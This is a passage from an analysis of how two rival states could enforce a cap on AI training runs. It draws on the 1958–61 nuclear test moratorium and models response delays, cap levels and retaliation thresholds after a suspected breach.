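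Theft could also end a lead. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on OpenAI's board, sees a one in three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the American government could exist within a year. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he argues that AI companies should pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their weights and research secrets, because China could otherwise steal a superintelligence halfway through its development. A might likewise steal B's forbidden model. That would narrow the gap without a new training run, but both rivals would then have a model they had promised not to build.

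### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61

The United States experienced a similar delay after the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing on 1 September 1961. The two countries and Britain had refrained from testing since November 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban. President Kennedy later said that the Soviet Union had been preparing in secret for many months. He counted more than 40 Soviet tests in two months, and later records list 57. The test on 30 October, of about 50 megatons, was the largest nuclear explosion in history.

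Kennedy authorised underground tests on 5 September, and the first took place ten days later. This in-kind response was quick but small. The largest explosion in that American series was 67 kilotons, less than a seven-hundredth of the largest Soviet one.

Atmospheric tests took much longer to restart, because the United States had let its capacity run down. The Air Force had closed its special unit for such tests on 16 August, 16 days before the Soviet tests began. Kennedy announced preparations in November, but the first American atmospheric test did not take place until April 1962, more than seven months after the Soviet Union resumed testing.

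The United States had known about the breach from the start, so all of this delay came from deciding and preparing. A may need longer than its five-month allowance for the same two stages.

Some of the delay was deliberate. Kennedy said in March 1962 that he would "much prefer" a treaty to more tests. New Zealand Press Association's *Kennedy Prefers Treaty To Tests* also mentions Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's warning that the Soviet Union would answer American atmospheric tests with new tests. These began in August, and records list 78 Soviet tests for 1962. The following year the two countries and Britain signed a treaty that banned all but underground tests.

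The Soviet Union could not unlearn what it had learned from its tests, just as B could not unlearn the results of its training run. But a bomb does not help design the next bomb. Both countries already had large arsenals, and the delay did not leave the United States permanently behind. In the equation, ε was probably negative for nuclear testing, so a late response was good enough.

Kennedy drew two lessons from the episode. Early in 1962 he asked for inspections to catch preparations for a test as well as monitors to detect the test itself, according to Time's *the atom decision to test*. In his January 1963 *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada*, he said the United States was keeping its "readiness to resume our test program at any time" and would not accept another indefinite moratorium. That year the government set up a programme to keep the equipment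 and skills for atmospheric tests in case the treaty collapsed, but it never resumed such tests.

### Buying time and what it costs

A can act sooner by keeping a training run ready to start, deciding faster, or responding to B's preparations. The table applies these changes to the original timing example, with ε set to zero.

| What A changes | Delay | B's lead when A restarts | How a false alarm becomes likelier or worse |
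|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 months | 5.7 | |
| Decides in two weeks instead of two months | 7.5 months | 4.2 | A has less time to hear B's explanation |
| Keeps a run ready to start | 6 months | 3.2 | B may take A's reserved chips for a planned breach |
| Does both | 4.5 months | 2.4 | Both dangers apply, and A can act on a mistake at once |
| Does both, and acts on preparations it spots two months sooner | 2.5 months | 1.6 | Most such preparations have innocent explanations |

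None of these changes removes B's lead. Acting on preparations helps A most in this example, but it is also the riskiest change, because A might have to act before any forbidden run has begun.

A and B could instead set the cap well below the level they consider dangerous. If the danger begins at 16 times the capability the cap allows, B needs four doublings, or 14.4 months, to reach it. A would restart 5.4 months before then and could use that time to press B to stop. If the danger begins at only four times that capability, B would reach it in 7.2 months, before A had restarted. The two states would also have to keep lowering the cap as methods improved.

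The drawbacks of a low cap are that it forbids useful models and makes breaches quicker to commit. The 100,000 H100s in B's data centre would need about 30 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, but only three days to reach 10²⁵ and about seven hours to reach 10²⁴. With a lower cap, monitors would have to explain short bursts of activity at many more sites, so they would raise more false alarms.

When a breach would give B an irreversible gain, retaliating on weaker evidence may seem justified. Suppose B's lasting advantage raises the harm from a missed breach from 100 to 300, while the harm from wrongful retaliation stays at 100. Under the earlier rule, A's threshold for retaliating falls from 50 per cent to 25 per cent. One alarm, which made a breach 32 per cent likely, would then be enough for A to retaliate, although B would probably be innocent.

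But if A's response is a large training run, A cannot take that back either. B would see a real breach and might train a forbidden model in reply. If this also raises the loss from wrongful retaliation to 300, the threshold returns to 50 per cent. A therefore has good reason to move quickly with steps it can undo, such as demanding an inspection, asking B to pause the suspected run and reserving chips, but much less reason to hurry into a matching run.
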